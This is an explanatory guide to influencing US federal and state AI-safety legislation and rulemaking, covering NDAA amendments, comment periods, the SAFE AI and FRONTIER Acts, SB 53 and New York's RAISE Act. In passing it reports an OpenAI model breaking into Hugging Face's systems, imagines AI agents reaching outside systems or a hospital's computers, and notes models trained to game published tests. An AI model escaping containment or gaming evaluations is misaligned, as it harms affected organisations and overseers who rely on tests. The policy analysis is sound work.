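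A reader's letter in The Washington Times, *Constituent emails democracy's lifeblood*, says a Cornell study found that lawmakers often can't tell real messages from AI-generated ones. That is a reasonable inference, but it goes slightly beyond what the study, by Kreps and Kriner, measured. An aide who suspects a machine wrote an email may still answer it rather than risk ignoring a real voter.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because GPT-3 was far less capable than today's models. A current model can produce thousands of messages that differ in wording and include invented personal details, so software that groups identical text is less useful. An address check still filters out people who don't live in the district, but it can't show who wrote the message. A careless or dishonest campaign can attach real addresses to text the residents never saw. An office that doubts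 a batch of mail can phone some of the senders and ask if they wrote it.

This weakens the case for personal emails. Staff valued them in 2010 partly because they took effort, and a polished paragraph no longer proves that the sender made an effort. Phone calls, visits and letters from people the aide has already met are harder to fake in large numbers. It does no harm for residents to tidy their grammar with AI, but the details should be their own, and they should be ready to discuss those details if the office calls. A group should never send a message in someone's name without showing that person the final text.

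### The Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition

A small local group can build the trust that mass email lacks. The Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition began in February 2026, and its founder spends two to six hours a week on it. The League of Women Voters of Greater Pittsburgh and the city's musicians' union joined early. Recruitment then slowed, well short of the fifteen organizations the founder had thought necessary, but the coalition still proved credible enough at its first meeting with a congressional aide.

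In the founder's method, a group recruits a few local organizations, lists them on a basic website, and phones the member's district office to ask for an in-person meeting, often within a week. Unlike PauseAI, the founder prefers to start in the district, because people make a better first impression face to face. With senators, the founder uses the district office mainly to get an introduction to the Washington aide who covers AI. The founder believes that someone who avoids the coalition's early mistakes could get a first meeting in about a month.

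The first aide the coalition met was already worried about AI risk and had urged the member of Congress to take it more seriously. The member replied that he needed to see that the issue was a top priority for his constituents. This may have been a polite way to put the aide off, but the coalition could act on it. A few dozen messages from Pittsburgh would answer his objection directly in a way that thousands from other cities would not.

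The founder sent the office reliable coverage of one of the summer's AI security incidents, which led to a longer meeting with the legislative assistant for AI. The assistant has welcomed further updates. The coalition asked for work toward an international treaty and for a nonbinding resolution calling for one. The resolution is the more practical request because a single member can introduce it.

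The coalition has not yet produced a law or even a public statement from the member, and this is one founder's account of one office. It does show how much a few hours a week can achieve. ControlAI also has local chapters, which could combine the two approaches by arranging meetings with an office while their members send it messages they wrote themselves.

An experiment with congressional schedulers supports having local people ask for meetings. The political scientist Michelle Chin and her colleagues asked 69 schedulers and senior House staff to fill in a calendar from a set of invented appointment requests. According to Magee, requests from constituents had a significant advantage, while those from political action committees, which donate to campaigns, did not. But in a later field experiment with 191 congressional offices, senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times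 as often when requests identified the visitors as donors rather than constituents.

### Getting people to write

Finding people to write to Congress may be harder than writing the message. In *Constituent Engagement Survey Results* (Moses, Neblo and Minozzi, 2025), about 21% of 1,001 US adults said they had contacted a member of Congress in the past year; other estimates range from 8% to 15%. Of those who hadn't, 40.5% thought members didn't care about people like them and 37.1% found it too difficult. An organizer can make it easier by sitting down with supporters for half an hour, finding the right web form and letting each person write.

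People are also much more likely to respond to a personal invitation. Hahrie Han, a political scientist, divided 3,750 members of a healthcare advocacy group into three sets and emailed them a request to sign a pledge. Magee reports that 3.7% signed after a standard email, 8.9% after one that mentioned their past contact with the group, and 11.0% after one that quoted their own earlier words. In a separate test of phone invitations to an event, 1.4% attended after a standard call and 11.0% after a more personal one.

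Frightening people can make them less likely to act. Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline emailed 101,451 people about climate change and told some of them that it threatened their health or food supply. The warnings made readers more concerned, but the health warning reduced the number who signed a petition by 13% and the food warning by 15%. In a later experiment, describing the health benefits of acting increased signatures. Human extinction from AI is a different kind of threat, but an organizer would be wise to tell supporters what a reporting rule could prevent, and which undecided senator they could persuade, before describing the worst that could happen.

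Practice helps once a group has secured a meeting. The Congressional Management Foundation gave food bank volunteers 40 hours of training over four months. Of the congressional staff who then met them, 97% agreed that they were "very prepared", compared with 12% who would say the same of a typical constituent. The foundation was reporting on its own training and did not show that it changed any votes. Few volunteers have 40 hours to spare, but an evening rehearsing the request and the three most likely questions would cover much of what an aide will ask.

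## Formal steps where outsiders can change federal policy

Congress and the federal agencies have regular procedures that give outsiders a chance to change policy. Anyone can comment on a proposed rule, but only a member of Congress can offer an amendment. Letters from constituents can persuade a senator to support a reporting clause, but the senator still needs a bill to put it in and a chance to amend that bill. The table gives the usual timing of these procedures, which varies from year to year.

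| Step | Usual timing | What to submit | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense bill | Early in the year for the committees' text, summer for floor amendments, autumn for the final deal | Amendment text and a one-page explanation | A member's defense aide, or Armed Services staff |
| Spending bills and report language | February to April | One or two sentences, with a dollar amount if needed | A member's appropriations aide |
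| Discussion draft | The first weeks after release | Replacement wording for particular sections | The sponsors' offices |
| Hearing | A week or two before, and up to two weeks after | Testimony, or a question for a witness | Committee staff |
| Government Accountability Office study | Any time, with results a year or more later | A question that auditors can answer | A committee leader's staff |
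| Request for information | Often 30 to 60 days | Evidence and specific advice | The agency |
| Proposed rule | Often 30 to 60 days | Evidence, objections and replacement wording | The agency |

### The annual defense bill

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets military policy for the year ahead. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Ordinary AI bills have a much worse record. Eleven cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

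Members therefore use the NDAA to pass bills that have little to do with defense. The latest NDAA, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has nine divisions, including a water projects bill and the Fix Our Forests Act.

The best time to propose a clause is early in the year, when the Armed Services committees collect members' requests and their staff write the base text, which the committees then amend. In 2026 the House committee finished in early June after a 14-hour debate, according to the Washington Examiner's *House Armed Services Committee advances $1.15 trillion NDAA after 14 hour debate* (2026). House members who want to amend the bill on the floor must first submit their text to the Rules Committee. The House passed its bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, according to Lee's *House Passes $1.15 Trillion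 Defense Spending Bill* (2026). Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version the week before because they opposed the war in Iran.

Senators file hundreds of amendments to the annual defense bill (NDAA), and most never get a separate vote. The two senior members of the Armed Services Committee usually combine uncontroversial ones into a package. An amendment with sponsors from both parties has the best chance of getting in. For example, Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, filed one on cooperation against AI security risks. The Senate ordered it to "lie on the table", which made it available for a vote but didn't guarantee one. The text, printed in the Congressional Record, begins with an instruction to insert it "at the appropriate place in subtitle G of title X" and borrows two definitions from a 2015 cybersecurity law. Advocates can copy this format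 and use definitions that already exist in law, which gives opponents less to dispute.

A clause outside the Armed Services committees' jurisdiction usually also needs approval from the leaders of the committee that handles its subject. The 72-hour reporting clause would need the Commerce Committee's approval. A narrower version, covering only companies that sell AI models to the Pentagon, would protect fewer people but could need only the Armed Services committees' approval.

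### How chip export controls got into the bill

In 2025 the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) contained the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China. Nvidia, the leading maker of those chips, led a lobbying effort to remove it, with White House backing, and the provision was dropped, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

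The Senate's bill again contained export controls in 2026. The House version still did not in November, and opponents wanted to keep them out. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) argued on November 17 that Congress should protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry.

The politics changed in early December, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before Congress. Federal prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore, helped smuggle Nvidia's products to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang denied knowing that anyone was diverting chips. On December 3, Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to let three export bills into the NDAA. Faisal reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed, so the bills needed only his approval to be included.

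One of the bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop companies from selling chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location. The Match Act covers chipmaking equipment. All three are in the House's final version of the NDAA, and on December 9 The Business Times reported that Congress was on track to pass them within days.

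The criticism of Huang helped, but lawmakers had been working on the bills for months and could hardly have acted in a week without finished text. Scott gave his approval before the public hearing began, so Huang's answers there cannot explain his decision, although the allegations might.

Supporters of the GAIN AI Act also had legislative text, but negotiators removed it in private at the end. An advocate should therefore ask an aide in September, rather than December, which committee leaders have to approve a provision and which of them have not yet done so. In 2026, asking this would have pointed the advocate to Scott.

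### The 99 to 1 vote on state AI laws

The Republican budget bill of 2025 was also an attractive place to add provisions, because reconciliation let the Senate pass it by simple majority. The House approved its version on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. A short provision in that version would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said she had voted for the bill without knowing the provision was there.

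The Byrd rule limits what a reconciliation bill can include. Any senator can challenge a provision that does not change federal spending or revenue, or whose effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to its policy aim. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on whether the challenge is valid. If it is, keeping the provision takes 60 votes.

A flat ban on state AI laws would have failed the Byrd rule's test, so Senator Ted Cruz rewrote it to put federal broadband funding at risk for states that enforced their AI laws. The parliamentarian accepted this at first, then told Cruz to make clear that only $500 million in new funding was at stake, not the existing $42 billion program. Senator Maria Cantwell argued that the wording still threatened the larger sum. The Byrd rule had reduced the ban to a condition on a fairly small grant and given opponents a new argument, since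 every state wanted the broadband money.

Cruz then agreed to a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, who withdrew her support a day later. Reconciliation limits the hours of debate but not the number of amendments, so Blackburn could offer one without permission from a committee or the majority leader. Early on July 1, senators voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the provision. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against.

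The margin makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Even Cruz voted to remove the provision, because he had lost and saw no point in making his colleagues defend it. Two days earlier he had seemed close to winning. Supporters of preemption tried and failed to add it to the NDAA that autumn, and Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December.

Outsiders could try to influence the bill at each stage. Before the House vote, they could tell members what was in it. Aides from both parties argue Byrd rule cases before the parliamentarian in private, so a lawyer could send Cantwell's staff evidence that the money was a pretext. Seventeen Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders against the moratorium. Their letter was probably more useful than another one from a technology group, because Republican senators had to decide whether to side with their own governors.

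### Spending bills and report language

The NDAA can authorize a program, but the money comes from appropriations bills. Congress is supposed to pass twelve of them before the fiscal year begins on October 1. The Commerce, Justice, Science bill funds NIST, which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Early in the year, members send the appropriations subcommittees their requests for programs and for report language, which is instructions to agencies in the committee report that accompanies a bill. Each office sets its own deadline for outsiders, often several weeks before the subcommittee's. A request can be very short. The advocate who worries that the Center has too few staff to read incident reports could submit this:

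> The Committee directs the Center to report within 180 days on the staff and funding it would need to receive reports of serious AI incidents and respond to them within 72 hours.

This suits an office that is not ready to support a mandatory rule. It is a request for information, costs little and would give the sponsor of a later bill an official estimate.

Small sums can matter too. In March 2024, the statement accompanying that year's spending law provided up to $10 million to establish the AI Safety Institute (now the Center), which no law had authorized. "Up to" sets a maximum but no minimum, so an advocate who wants an agency to spend the money should ask for "not less than".

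Report language usually does not bind an agency, but officials tend to follow it because the same subcommittee sets their budget the next year. If asked for a report, they can still comply by delivering a thin one months late. Congress also often misses the October deadline and extends the previous year's funding for weeks or months, which delays new instructions.

### What comments did to a House AI bill

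A discussion draft is bill text or an outline that sponsors release for comment before introducing the bill. At that stage, they can accept changes without holding a vote or admitting that the bill was wrong.

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. In the announcement on Obernolte's website, Trahan asked workers, researchers and the public for input. According to Roll Call, the draft's frontier rules would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they handle catastrophic risk. The draft defined this as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

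Most of the criticism was about preemption. The draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) pointed out that the draft defined development broadly, as anything a developer does or directs before deployment. A document from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) said the draft would displace a California law on publishing summaries of training data and part of another on watermarking AI-generated content.

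Opponents began campaigning before the release. In a May 21 letter published by Tech Oversight (2026), a coalition urged Trahan to reject any deal that preempted state AI laws. The advocacy group ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts, her home state. On the day of the release, a group of House Democrats said in the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *STATEMENT* (2026) that they did not support the draft "as it currently stands". LawAI, a think tank, thought Congress should not pass the draft as written, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

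After seven weeks of feedback, Trahan and Obernolte introduced part of the draft in July as the FRONTIER Act. By then the preemption covered only the catastrophic risks that the bill regulated, so states could still make laws on child safety, privacy and consumer protection. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, had opposed the June draft but offered to work on it. The group later called the new bill "the best proposal (so far)", according to an *ICYMI* release from Trahan's office.

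Trahan has an obvious interest in saying that she listened, but Public Knowledge took both positions in public, and anyone can compare the June and July texts. That makes this better evidence of influence than most advocates can offer, though it does not show whose comment mattered. The coalition, the lawyers and the sponsors of the advertisements all objected to the same clause, and Trahan may have responded to the pressure more than to the arguments.

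The bill kept changing after its introduction. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add language on containing models after an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that he also pushed for a September markup. This gave anyone who knew how to isolate a model during a test a chance to contribute. In November, Trahan revised the bill again.

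A third proposal appeared on November 19, when Sara Jacobs (D-California), Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) and Don Beyer (D-Virginia) published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Beyer said they were still seeking input on the text from experts and safety leaders (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A discussion draft followed about two weeks later. The table compares the proposals, using the sponsors' pages and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

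| | Great American AI Act, June | FRONTIER Act, July | FRONTIER Act, November revision | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Trahan (D) | Jacobs (D), Maloy (R), Beyer (D) |
| Stage | Discussion draft | Introduced bill | Revised bill | Outline, then discussion draft |
| State laws | Displaces laws on AI development for three years | Displaces laws on the catastrophic risks it covers | Leaves stronger state laws in place | Leaves stronger state laws in place |
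| Who checks the models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |

The November version of the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act would both let the government block dangerous models, but only the SAFE AI Act would set binding federal safety standards. Hashim and colleagues considered the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the current bills, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. The MONITOR Act, a Senate bill from Schiff, would restrict release further by requiring a license for each advanced model.

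Trahan's changes may have lost the bill a sponsor. Obernolte, who had wanted a uniform national standard, was not formally on the revised bill in early December, although Trahan said they were still talking. Nobody has shown that removing preemption was the reason, but an advocate who wins a change should ask which sponsor might leave because of it.

These bills will all lapse in early January unless they become law first. Comments sent in December are still useful because the sponsors will have to decide what to reintroduce. The SAFE AI Act would require incident reporting, so the hospital security chief in Ogden could send her 72-hour wording to Maloy's office as well as to Senator John Curtis.

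### Improving one phrase in the SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act is the first of these bills to address how fast AI improves. Its draft would let the Center require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or to bounds on the inputs they use to develop frontier models. Hashim and colleagues note that this could in effect allow the Center to ban fully automated AI research.

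A technical reader would object to the phrase because a growth rate needs a scale, and capabilities have no obvious one. Developers usually measure capabilities with tests, but scores can rise quickly or slowly for reasons that have little to do with how much the model has improved.

A simple model of test scores shows why. Suppose the chance that an AI model passes a task is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x is its ability relative to the difficulty of the task. If x rises from −3 to −2, the pass rate goes from 5% to 12%. If x rises from −0.5 to 0.5, the pass rate goes from 38% to 62%. Ability improves by one unit both times, but the pass rate rises more than three times as much in the second case. A limit of 10 percentage points per quarter would allow the first improvement and forbid the second. A company could also stay under the limit by choosing tests that its models nearly always fail.

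Scores also depend on the testing conditions, since the same model may do much better with a web browser, more attempts or more computing time. A limit on inputs is easier to measure because companies know how much computing power they use, but a better algorithm can make a model more capable without using more of it.

The comment to the sponsors could identify the phrase, include the calculation and suggest an addition:

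> The Center shall publish the tests, the scale and the time interval for measuring growth in capabilities, and shall review them at least once a year. A developer shall test every frontier model, including models it uses only internally, with the tools and computing budget that the Center specifies, and shall report the uncertainty in each result.

This makes the sponsors' policy enforceable without changing it. It also gives the Center more work. Companies may train their models to do well on published tests, so the comment should suggest that the Center keep some questions secret. Readers who oppose limiting the pace of AI should say so in a separate comment, because an aide who suspects that a technical correction is an attempt to kill the clause will probably ignore both the correction and the objection.

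### Hearing testimony and written questions

Committee staff choose most witnesses a week or two before a hearing. The chair's party picks the majority of them, but the minority usually gets at least one. A researcher who wants to testify should send the committee aide a short biography, a summary of their planned testimony, and a link to a video of themselves answering questions. Staff prefer witnesses who can explain things calmly under pressure. House witnesses from outside government must also disclose certain federal grants, federal contracts, and payments from foreign governments.

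Witnesses at congressional hearings typically get five minutes to speak, but their written statements can be much longer and include proposed wording for a bill. People who are not invited to testify can ask a committee member to add a statement to the record. This is easy but rarely changes anything unless the advocate also sends the statement to the aide writing the bill.

Suggesting a question is often a better use of time. At the Huang hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether Huang had "counted every one" of the chips Nvidia sent to Megaspeed, as he had told Bloomberg. Others can check the answer to a question that specific, whereas if she had asked whether he took export controls seriously, he would only have said yes.

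After a hearing, members can also send witnesses written questions, known as questions for the record. Committees set their own deadlines, often between a few days and two weeks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on December 17. The hearing is likely to concentrate on chip exports, but Lutnick's department also runs the Center, so a senator could ask in writing:

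> In each of the past six months, how many of the Center's staff could have begun work within 72 hours on a report that an AI model had broken into a hospital's computers?

Asking for monthly numbers makes it harder for officials to reply with only a general statement about the department's commitment to safety. They can still reply late or vaguely, and after January some of the senators who asked will have less power to insist on a better answer. If the reply is useful, the advocate can quote it when asking for staff funding.

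### Asking for a Government Accountability Office study

An individual member of Congress's request for a Government Accountability Office (GAO) study may wait indefinitely, so the first step is to find a committee chair or ranking member who will sign the request. An amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) can also require a study, and members who dislike regulation may accept a study.

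The question should be narrow enough for auditors to settle with documents and interviews. "Is advanced AI safe?" is too broad, but GAO can answer "Does the Center have the staff, authority and secure computers to handle incident reports?" by comparing what the Center has with what the work would need.

In 2024, for example, GAO reviewed federal agencies' assessments of AI risks to critical infrastructure in sectors such as energy and health care. It reported that none of the assessments had fully measured both how likely an attack or failure was and how much harm it would do. GAO recommended that the Department of Homeland Security improve its instructions to the agencies, and the department agreed. Someone making the same criticism in an op-ed would have had no such way to get an official reply.

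GAO tracks its recommendations and reports that agencies carry out around 70% of them within four years. That is a good rate, but AI can change a lot in four years. Requesting a study can also backfire, since opponents of a bill may argue that Congress should wait for the results. If the bill is already moving, it is safer to ask for a study of how to implement it.

### What the White House received for its AI plan

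A request for information is an agency's public call for views before it decides what to do. In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for ideas for an AI Action Plan, with a deadline of March 15. It received 10,068 comments and published them in April. The plan came out on July 23 with more than 90 recommended actions.

The White House did not explain how it used the comments, so it is hard to tell how much they mattered. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, collected many of the recommendations in a searchable database, which lets readers compare them with the plan. But a match does not show that a comment influenced the plan, because officials may have intended to do the same thing anyway, and large companies could also talk to them directly.

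Two leading companies got mixed results. OpenAI had asked for federal preemption of state AI laws and for protection of developers' ability to train models on copyrighted material. The plan told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal funds, a much weaker measure than preemption, and did not settle the copyright dispute. Anthropic had asked the government to test AI models for national security risks and to tighten export controls. The plan gave the Center a role in such tests and suggested using location features to keep advanced chips out of restricted countries. Yet that same month, the administration agreed to let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China.

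A general warning about AI is unlikely to stand out among 10,000 comments. A researcher has better odds when responding to a narrower request for information. In January 2026, for example, the Center asked how to secure AI agents, which are AI systems that can take actions on a computer. Someone who had tested those systems could give the Center's staff results they wanted and did not have.

The comment should answer the agency's questions in order, put the recommendation on the first page and attach the data. It should also say what evidence would change the author's mind, since the officials reading it are still deciding. The agency has no general duty to reply to the comment and can drop the subject without explanation.

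### Proposed rules and the duty to answer comments

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 normally requires an agency writing a binding rule to publish a proposed version in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and invite comments, usually through Regulations.gov. The agency then publishes the final rule with an explanation. This procedure is called notice-and-comment rulemaking.

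The agency "must consider and respond to significant comments", as the Supreme Court put it in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). A significant comment raises a point that, if correct, would require a change to the rule or cast doubt on the agency's reasoning. The agency may reject the point, but it has to explain why. If it doesn't, a court can find the rule "arbitrary and capricious" and send it back or strike it down.

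The Supreme Court applied this duty in *Ohio v. EPA* (2024). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had a plan to reduce air pollution that drifts across state lines, and had calculated its costs and benefits assuming that 23 states would take part. Commenters warned that the calculation might not hold if some states dropped out, and about half later did. The Court voted 5–4 to pause the plan because the EPA had probably not answered this concern adequately. Justice Amy Coney Barrett argued in dissent that the commenters had not raised the objection clearly. Anyone who may later want a court to rely on a comment should state the objection in one plain sentence.

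The duty is to answer arguments, regardless of how many people make them. If 5,000 people send the same paragraph, the agency can answer them all with one reply. A single comment with new data may require a reply of several pages, and officials may find it easier to change the rule. Regulations.gov advises that one well-supported comment is often more influential than a thousand form letters.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments in 2017 on its proposal to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. It went ahead with the repeal, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. A college student had submitted more than 7 million of the fake comments, and the broadband industry had paid for a campaign that produced another 8.5 million.

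Santa Clara County, California, made a more specific objection, warning that slower connections could interfere with emergency services. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld most of the repeal but ordered the FCC to reconsider its effect on public safety, because the agency had not dealt with that concern. The county's few pages had more effect in court than millions of messages. But the FCC kept the repeal after reconsidering it in 2020, so even a successful comment may only lead an agency to explain its decision better, not change it.

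Comments also tend to work better for some groups than for others. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined about 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments, and found that agencies changed their final rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but not in the direction other commenters wanted. Businesses often have data about their own operations that nobody else can supply. AI researchers have an advantage over most citizens' groups because they can run a test and submit the result.

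Suppose Congress passes the 72-hour clause and the Commerce Department proposes a rule to define a "covered incident". A useful comment might begin as follows, with invented figures:

> The proposed definition would require reports of harmless events. When we applied it to 400 logged tests of AI agents, it covered 62 events, 58 of which were agents opening files that a tester had forgotten to mark as permitted. If the definition excluded harmless access that the developer contains within the test environment, it would omit those 58 events and keep the four in which an agent reached an outside system.

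The commenter should attach the logs, or a version with private details removed, so that officials can check the count. The commenter should also acknowledge that, under the proposed change, a developer might wrongly call an event harmless, and could suggest that companies keep records of the excluded events for the Center to inspect.

Rules take a long time, and a new president can stop them. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that developers of the most powerful AI models report regularly on their safety tests and security. The department allowed 30 days for comments but had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025.

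Agencies can also avoid the procedure. Congress exempted most export control rules from it, so the Commerce Department can change what chips companies may sell to China without asking for comments first. The White House can pressure companies without writing a rule. In early December 2026, according to Hashim and colleagues, its SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Advocates who wanted to influence what those auditors would check had no formal comment process and would have had to contact the officials directly.

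## Influencing state AI laws

Illinois has followed California and New York in enacting a law on frontier models. Advocates can often achieve more per hour in a state capitol than in Washington. The main risk is that Congress or a federal court will later override a state law.

### Why states can be easier to influence

Many state legislators have only one or two aides, and some have none of their own. A researcher who can explain what a computing threshold covers may be the only technical adviser on a bill. State districts are also usually smaller than congressional districts, so a few messages from constituents can have more influence. A member of Utah's House, for example, represents about 45,000 people. California is a partial exception, since a state senator there represents nearly a million people and has professional staff.

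Utah's legislature meets for only 45 days, starting in January, so advocates learn within weeks whether a bill passed. But the draft has to be ready before the session opens. If the hospital security chief in Ogden wanted a state reporting law, she would need to find a legislator to sponsor it by the previous autumn.

Unlike Congress, most states also let any member of the public speak about a bill at a committee hearing, usually for two or three minutes.

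A law in one large state can also change what companies do elsewhere. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect", after carmakers that met California's pollution standards in cars they sold in other states. AI developers have reason to do the same, because they train a model once and release it nationally. If California makes a company publish its safety plan, people in Utah can read it too. The effect is weaker for incident reports, which a company can send confidentially to the one state that requires them.

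Other legislatures also copy laws from large states. California's law has already inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois, according to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026).

### How bills move in California and New York

In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is its "author", and the "sponsor" is often an outside group that proposed it. A sponsor typically writes the first draft, recruits witnesses and answers questions from committee staff. This takes months of work, but the author will normally consult the sponsor before accepting an amendment. New York has no equivalent role, so outside groups work informally with the legislators who carry the bill in each chamber.

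| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| When to bring a legislator the idea | Autumn, for introduction by late February | Autumn, for a session that starts in January |
| Public testimony | Open at committee hearings | Rare on individual bills |
| Final votes | End of August or mid-September | Usually June |
| Governor's decision | Within about a month of the session's end | As late as December |
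| When the governor negotiates changes | Mostly before the final vote | Often after it |

California's legislative committees publish an analysis of each bill that lists its supporters and opponents. A group should send its letter about a week before the hearing so that staff can include it in the analysis. At the hearing, two people on each side usually get a few minutes to speak, and everyone else gives only their name, organization and position on the bill.

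Bills that would cost California a significant amount then go to the "suspense file". In May and August, the appropriations committees announce which of these bills will survive and how they will be amended, with almost no public debate. An advocate should ask the bill author's aide beforehand which amendments the committee wants, because it may be too late to argue once the committee announces them. The final text must be public for 72 hours before the last vote.

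New York's governor can negotiate changes to a bill after both chambers have passed it, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains. The governor signs the original bill, and legislative leaders agree to pass a second one, called a chapter amendment, with the changes. If supporters stop campaigning when the legislature votes in June, the governor's staff will hear mostly from opponents. Supporters should send the staff a short list of the most important clauses, explain why each one matters, and keep the bill's sponsors informed.

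### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. By that summer, the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 calculations to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

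In July 2024 Anthropic sent Wiener a list of changes it wanted, and in August he accepted several. He dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and limited the attorney general's power to sue before a model had caused harm. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but OpenAI still opposed it. Eight of California's members of Congress also intervened, an unusual move according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

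Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them, so it could give the public a false sense of security. He also asked a group of experts led by the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes and the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to advise the state. The group published a draft report in March 2025, invited comments and released the final version in June. It recommended more disclosure of companies' safety practices, independent checks, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents.

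Senator Scott Wiener had introduced SB 53 that January, with whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. On July 9 he drew on the experts' advice to add disclosure requirements for the largest AI companies, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed a later version on September 29, exactly a year after the veto.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. Unlike SB 1047, the law does not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. The July version of the bill would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

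*California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill. Late amendments also narrowed which workers qualify for whistleblower protection, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

The sponsors put the subject on the legislature's agenda, but the experts probably did more to get a law signed. Newsom had chosen them himself, so he could not easily reject a bill based on their advice. The comment period on their draft therefore gave other researchers a valuable chance to influence the law, although nobody has shown which comments the experts used.

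### The RAISE Act

Assembly member Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act in early 2025. He argued that AI companies needed to have a safety plan, let a third party review it, not fire employees who raise concerns, and disclose major security incidents. An amendment removed the third-party review and whistleblower requirements before the legislature passed the bill in June. Bores's office believed that state labor law already covered most of the whistleblower section.

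Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly backed her December proposal to use California's wording by threatening to veto the bill. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She and Bores agreed on a compromise, and she signed the original bill on December 19. Legislators introduced the chapter amendment on January 6, 2026, and she signed it on March 27. The table compares the two versions, drawing on MultiState and on Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

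| | Passed in June 2025 | Signed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required | Required |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Prohibited | Allowed, but the company must publish a summary of its risk assessment |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, to the attorney general | Within 72 hours, to a new state office |
| Smaller models trained to imitate frontier models | Covered | Not covered |
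| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| State office with power to write rules | None | Created, with fees from large developers |

The amendment removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fines by 90%, but the public record doesn't show which of these changes technology companies asked for. Bores kept the 72-hour deadline. The final law also lets the new office require more reporting without another bill, which makes it stronger than the June bill in that respect.

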